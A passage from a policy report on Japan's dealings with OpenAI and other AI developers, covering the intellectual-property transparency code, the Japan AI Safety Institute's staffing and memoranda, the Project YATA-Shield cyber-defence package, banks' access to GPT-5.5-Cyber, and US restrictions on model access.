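The group's work led to the draft code of December 2025, on which the government received 2,161 comments. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, some commenters wanted binding rules, and others wanted the government to consider a law if enough companies ignored the code. The government adopted the code on 25 August 2026 without making it binding, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*.

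The final text, in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, has three principles:

- A company should publish an overview of its models, training data and web crawlers, the programs that collect pages from the web. It should also describe how it protects intellectual property, including any technical measures against infringing outputs.
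- If a rights holder is in legal proceedings or preparing for them, the company should say whether its training data included particular web addresses.
- A user who generates something that resembles another person's work can ask the same question. The user has to supply the output and the prompt, and promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings.

The code covers foreign companies whose services are available in Japan, including OpenAI. As the draft did, it lets companies either comply or explain why they don't. It does not require them to reveal trade secrets. A company that says it has no system for answering requests should also say when it expects to have one, but a reasoned statement that disclosure is technically impossible counts as an explanation. According to the Cabinet Office's filing form, the government lists the companies that accept the code without reviewing what they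 disclose.

Under the second principle, the studio with the fox detective could give the address of its official website and ask whether the developer had trained on it. A "yes" would help prove that the video derived from the studio's drawings, though it would not make the training unlawful. The principle would not cover asking whether the series was anywhere in the training data, for example through copies on websites the studio did not know about. The code also does not call for companies to get permission before their models generate a character, so it falls short of what Taira had asked for.

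Companies could submit their acceptance from 26 October 2026. Five did so on the first day, including Google but not OpenAI, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*. That count comes from a list the government updated on 27 October, and OpenAI may have joined since.

Google published the overview but declined to answer questions about individual web addresses. It argued that a model does not store its training data or the addresses the data came from, that Google has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a given address, and that answering could reveal trade secrets. The first argument is weak, because the question is about the data used in training, not what remains in the model. The second is stronger, but the code encourages companies to keep training logs for a time, which could make such questions easier to answer. SB Intuitions, a Japanese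 developer, agreed to answer them within reasonable limits.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group that lists OpenAI as a member, welcomed the statements in the revised draft that the code is not legally binding and does not force companies to disclose trade secrets. OpenAI's own view of the code is not known and may differ from the BSA's on some points.

OpenAI, together with Google and Microsoft, has announced support for a common signal that website owners can use to refuse AI training, as reported in ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026). Owners add the signal to robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, instead of addressing each AI company separately. This makes opting out easier, but only for people who control a website. Nintendo could put the signal on its own pages, but not on the many other sites that show pictures of Mario.

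## The AI Safety Institute memorandum and access to models for cyber defence

On 29 May 2026, OpenAI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan AISI. On the same day, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama that some Japanese financial institutions would get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws. A bank uses such a model to check its own software, whereas a safety institute would test the model itself to learn what harm it could do and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI has given Japanese companies access for defence, but there is no public evidence that it has given Japan AISI a model to evaluate.

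### Japan AISI's size and powers

Japan founded the institute soon after Britain and the United States founded theirs. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency oversee, according to slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The Digital Agency is also OpenAI's partner in the 2025 agreement. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, along with five related organisations, including the research institute RIKEN. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, assesses its projects. Murakami is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

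The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges the drawbacks of this structure in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information rules, and says its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay and conditions also make it hard to recruit AI specialists.

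In March 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. It counted about 200 at its British counterpart and about 60 each at the American institute and the EU's AI Office. In January, METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) had attributed the institute's inadequate work on safety and security to weak staffing and funding. Cabinet Office slides from May 2026 list 380 million yen for the Japanese institute in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, compared with an initial £100 million for the British one.

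Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 to aim for a staff of 200 at the AI Safety Institute, as in Britain. The first AI Basic Plan, adopted four days later, called for doubling the staff immediately. *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026), a slide deck for a May 2026 meeting, shows planned growth from 30 people to 60, which would still be less than a third of the British institute's size.

So far the institute has mostly helped companies check their own AI. Its evaluation guide covers ten aspects of safety, and a second guide explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released a free tool that turns the guides into tests. Some are automated and run on existing software, such as the British institute's Inspect. Others are questions for people to answer, including whether the developer properly tracks where its data came from and whether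 there is a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. The institute has kept revising the evaluation guide, and IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026) cites a version from July 2026.

The institute has more experience testing models with other countries. It belongs to a ten-member network, which Britain now coordinates, and took part in joint exercises whose results came out in 2025. One examined how to evaluate language models in different languages, which matters to Japan because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese.

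The institute's own testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is still mainly a plan. In its March 2026 report, the institute said it would start building an environment for third-party evaluation and later use it to study the misuse of frontier AI. It also planned to give technical support to investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, for example into deepfakes or copyright infringement. If the government investigated OpenAI over another product like Sora, the institute could be advising the investigators about a company it cooperates with.

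Because the Act does not require developers to have their models tested, the ruling party's digital policy group wanted to make the institute attractive to them. In an urgent proposal of December 2025, reproduced in the Cabinet Office slides, the group called for developers around the world to commission Japan AISI to evaluate their models before release. The institute would at first rely on other organisations for technical work and later do it itself. The group also wanted it to sign cooperation agreements with the main developers, which has proved easier than the proposal's other aims.

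### What the memorandum covers

According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), OpenAI and the institute will "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, cybersecurity and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. They agree to exchange views on safety in particular industries, share knowledge of evaluation methods, and keep discussing AI safety and cybersecurity. They will also consider how to make evaluations and benchmarks usable internationally.

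The announcement gives the title, the date and this short summary. The summary does not mention access to unreleased models, a duty to test anything, a deadline, a budget or a named project. The full text does not appear to be public and could contain more, but it would be odd for an announcement about AI safety to leave out a firm promise of early access.

The part on particular industries may be the most practical. Japan AISI already runs working groups on healthcare and robotics, and more than 30 organisations take part in its wider programme of industry trials. A hospital could combine its knowledge of which wrong answers would hurt a patient with OpenAI's knowledge of how its models tend to go wrong. They could then design a better test than either could alone, using models already on the market. The institute has not announced any such project with OpenAI.

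Little is known about contacts between OpenAI and Japan AISI before the memorandum. The institute's report for the year to March 2026 mentions exchanges of opinion with overseas AI companies but does not name them. No joint work has been made public since the memorandum, which in August 2026 was still the only entry about OpenAI in the institute's list of international activities, Japan AI Safety Institute's *活動(International)*. The two sides may well have met privately and exchanged views without publishing anything, but outsiders cannot tell whether the memorandum has changed how either of them tests models.

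### Agreements with other institutes

Anthropic signed a similar memorandum with Japan AISI seven months earlier, on 29 October 2025. It concerns the "science of AI evaluation" and commits the two sides to exchange information and best practices on how companies assess their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). The public summary does not mention early access either. OpenAI's memorandum also covers cybersecurity and particular industries, but its wording is slightly more tentative because its stated aim is to explore cooperation. Japan AISI seems to have offered the two companies much the same kind of relationship.

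OpenAI's August 2024 agreement with the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), goes much further because it covers access to models before their release. Testing before release lets evaluators report a problem while the developer can still fix it or delay the launch. Although the agreement is voluntary, it gives evaluators models to test, and the Japanese summary includes no such provision.

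Britain's AI Security Institute also tests OpenAI's models and, according to the Cabinet Office slides, has privileged access to leading ones. Japanese banks were about to use GPT-5.5 when journalists asked Finance Minister Katayama how significant it was. She pointed to the British institute's finding that the model exceeded a certain threshold.

South Korea's agreement followed in June 2026 and is more like Japan's. South Korea's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI will share knowledge of evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). They will also exchange technical information to develop evaluation frameworks. This task is more definite than anything in the Japanese summary, though much depends on what information OpenAI provides.

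Japan's weaker terms may reflect what its institute can do. A team of 30 that is only starting to build its own testing environment could not do much with an unreleased model, and OpenAI would have to trust it to keep the model secure. On this view, exchanging methods is a sensible first step. But evaluators also learn by testing the newest systems, so an institute without access will find it harder to catch up. Murakami's slides from eight days before the signing cite Anthropic's decision to withhold its Claude Mythos model as a reason to test such models' cyber abilities in practice, and note that the British institute had already tested various models.

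### Project YATA-Shield

Claude Mythos also prompted the government's work on cyber defence. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it could find security flaws. Instead, it let selected technology companies and makers of critical software use the model for defence under its Project Glasswing programme. Japan's government worried that attackers would soon have similar tools and that Japanese companies did not yet have them for defence.

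On 18 May the government adopted a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror in Japanese tradition. The package covers operators of critical infrastructure in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It also urges government agencies and software vendors to strengthen their defences with advanced AI, according to Sakamaki's *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (2026).

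An official summary, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, gives different advice to different groups:

- Infrastructure operators should treat security as a necessary investment and quickly install patches, the updates that repair flaws.
- Government agencies should review how they manage patches, and the National Cybersecurity Office will audit their precautions.
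- Software vendors should use advanced AI to find flaws before release, and get patches to customers early when they find flaws later.

The government's own tasks include working more closely with foreign agencies and large technology companies. It also plans to start with finance and apply what it learns to other sectors. Masaaki Taira, the former digital minister who had criticised OpenAI over Sora 2, said in Adnkronos' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* that attackers are especially likely to target the financial industry.

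Japan AISI's role in the package is to provide technical support. Taira said that it and the National Cybersecurity Office would "thoroughly support" the Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks. The institute could therefore help decide how banks should use models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. But it could help a bank use a model safely without OpenAI letting it test the model's dangerous abilities, and the official summary does not mention such tests. According to the summary, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5-Cyber only to certain verified users.

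### GPT-5.5-Cyber for Japanese banks

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May 2026 as a limited preview for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, two weeks after releasing the general model GPT-5.5. It provides cyber tools to approved users through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI restricts access because attackers and defenders can use the same capabilities. For example, a bank's security team might ask the model to examine the code behind its payment system. If the model finds a flaw, the team can confirm it and then write, test and install a patch, but a criminal with the same model could use the flaw to break in.

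By 20 May OpenAI had announced that it would provide the model to the Japanese government and selected companies, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys Advanced Cyber Defense AI Model in Japan* (2026). Nine days later Katayama met Kwon and told reporters about access for financial institutions. The transcript, the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), is slightly unclear about when that access began. Katayama first said that OpenAI "would" provide it, but when a reporter asked, she said she understood that the institutions already had it and that work would now begin.

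Katayama declined to name the institutions, calling them "major institutions of the kind you would imagine". Jiji Press, citing sources, had already identified them as the country's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank, in a story carried by Adnkronos as *Japan’s 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI’s New AI Model* (2026). The banks also wanted access to Claude Mythos. *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says*, a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, refers to the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5, while the official transcript specifies GPT-5.5-Cyber.

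Katayama described the access as "set out in a memorandum". OpenAI signed its memorandum with Japan AISI that day, but the institute's summary does not mention banks or the supply of a model, so Katayama may have meant a separate document. She said the contracts were between private parties, so the government might not control their terms.

This makes it harder to spread the benefits. When asked how power companies and hospitals would learn from the banks, Katayama said the banks' technology vendors also work for other major institutions and could apply their know-how there. She was less sure about sectors without similar relationships of trust. A government working group on AI threats, which she compared to Glasswing, was another possible channel. A bank might tell such a group which precautions worked, but would have good reasons not to share details of its own weaknesses.

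OpenAI soon found more Japanese customers for its cyber tools. Hitachi, which says it operates 15,000 systems for critical infrastructure in Japan, was to get access under OpenAI's "Japan Cyber Action Plan", according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal*. Hitachi's security centre would use the models to find flaws and test repairs, under human oversight. In June, SoftBank launched "Patching as a Service" for Japanese companies through its joint venture with OpenAI, Zawya reported. OpenAI also listed Japan among the countries with which it had cyber partnerships, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Unlike the cyber work, the safety memorandum has produced no known result.

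### How US limits affect Japan

Japan's access to frontier AI models depended on the US government as well as on the companies selling them. Katayama said OpenAI was acting "in coordination with the U.S. government" in deciding on the banks' access. She also said that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 and an upcoming version of Google's Gemini as models that Washington regarded as frontier AI. As she understood it, the United States would let organisations that met a certain standard of trustworthiness use them.

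At first this worked in OpenAI's favour. Bessent had told Japan that Mythos would be available within two weeks, but at the end of May Katayama was still waiting. She suggested that a planned executive order and Anthropic's relationship with the US Department of War might be complicating matters, and said OpenAI faced no such constraints. By 5 June the Japanese government and some financial institutions had access to Mythos, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

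Later that month the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns, according to Zawya's story on SoftBank's launch. The launch went ahead the following week with OpenAI's models, so the suspension apparently did not cover them. But Washington was also becoming more cautious about OpenAI. In June it asked the company to stagger the release of a new model, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. Japanese customers could therefore have to wait while approved American users start.

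The US government has also interfered with safety testing abroad, and even Britain, a close ally with the best-equipped foreign institute, needed American consent. The US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British institute until American authorities had assessed them, according to media reports cited in Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister announced that the institute would keep its early access after working closely with Washington.

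Japan AISI would probably need the same consent, so OpenAI may be unable to offer it early access even if the company wants to. This could help explain the memorandum's cautious wording, although the Anthropic memorandum was similar and predates the restrictions. Japan has less to lose in testing, because it has no known early access for Washington to withdraw. It is more exposed in cyber defence, where banks and infrastructure companies are starting to rely on American models. The Japanese government's policy of avoiding dependence on one supplier gives only partial protection, because the US government can restrict several suppliers at once.

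No US limit is known to have cut off a Japanese customer of OpenAI, though the rules could tighten. CAISI's evaluations were voluntary, but the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new AI models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such reviews might delay releases everywhere, including in Japan.

### The request for vulnerability data

In early November 2026 Japan planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, as well as for access to their models, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. The companies' models can find flaws in software that organisations around the world use, including many in Japan. Normally the finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and the public learns the details later. With an earlier warning, a Japanese power company could disconnect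 the affected system or watch it more closely until the patch arrived.

Early data would help organisations that lack access to GPT-5.5-Cyber or the staff to use it. The data would also be useful if Washington delayed a model's release abroad. But each additional recipient increases the risk that the details could leak before a patch exists, so a company would want to know who in Japan receives the data and how they protect it.

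The US government may also want a say. In July it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities found by AI and coordinate their responses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group focuses on services that Americans rely on. If OpenAI reports flaws to the group first, Japan may have to negotiate with the US government over how soon it hears about them.

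Japan had an urgent reason to ask. According to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026), attackers had recently broken into the systems of dozens of companies and government agencies and leaked client data, and the government announced an emergency package on 6 November. The $63 million package includes a team that will use AI to test for vulnerabilities, according to Ofonagoro's *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026).

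OpenAI will have competition for this work. According to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*, Google has offered Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber and to CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code. Like OpenAI's offer to the banks, Google's offer gives defenders early access but does not give Japan AISI a right to evaluate the model.
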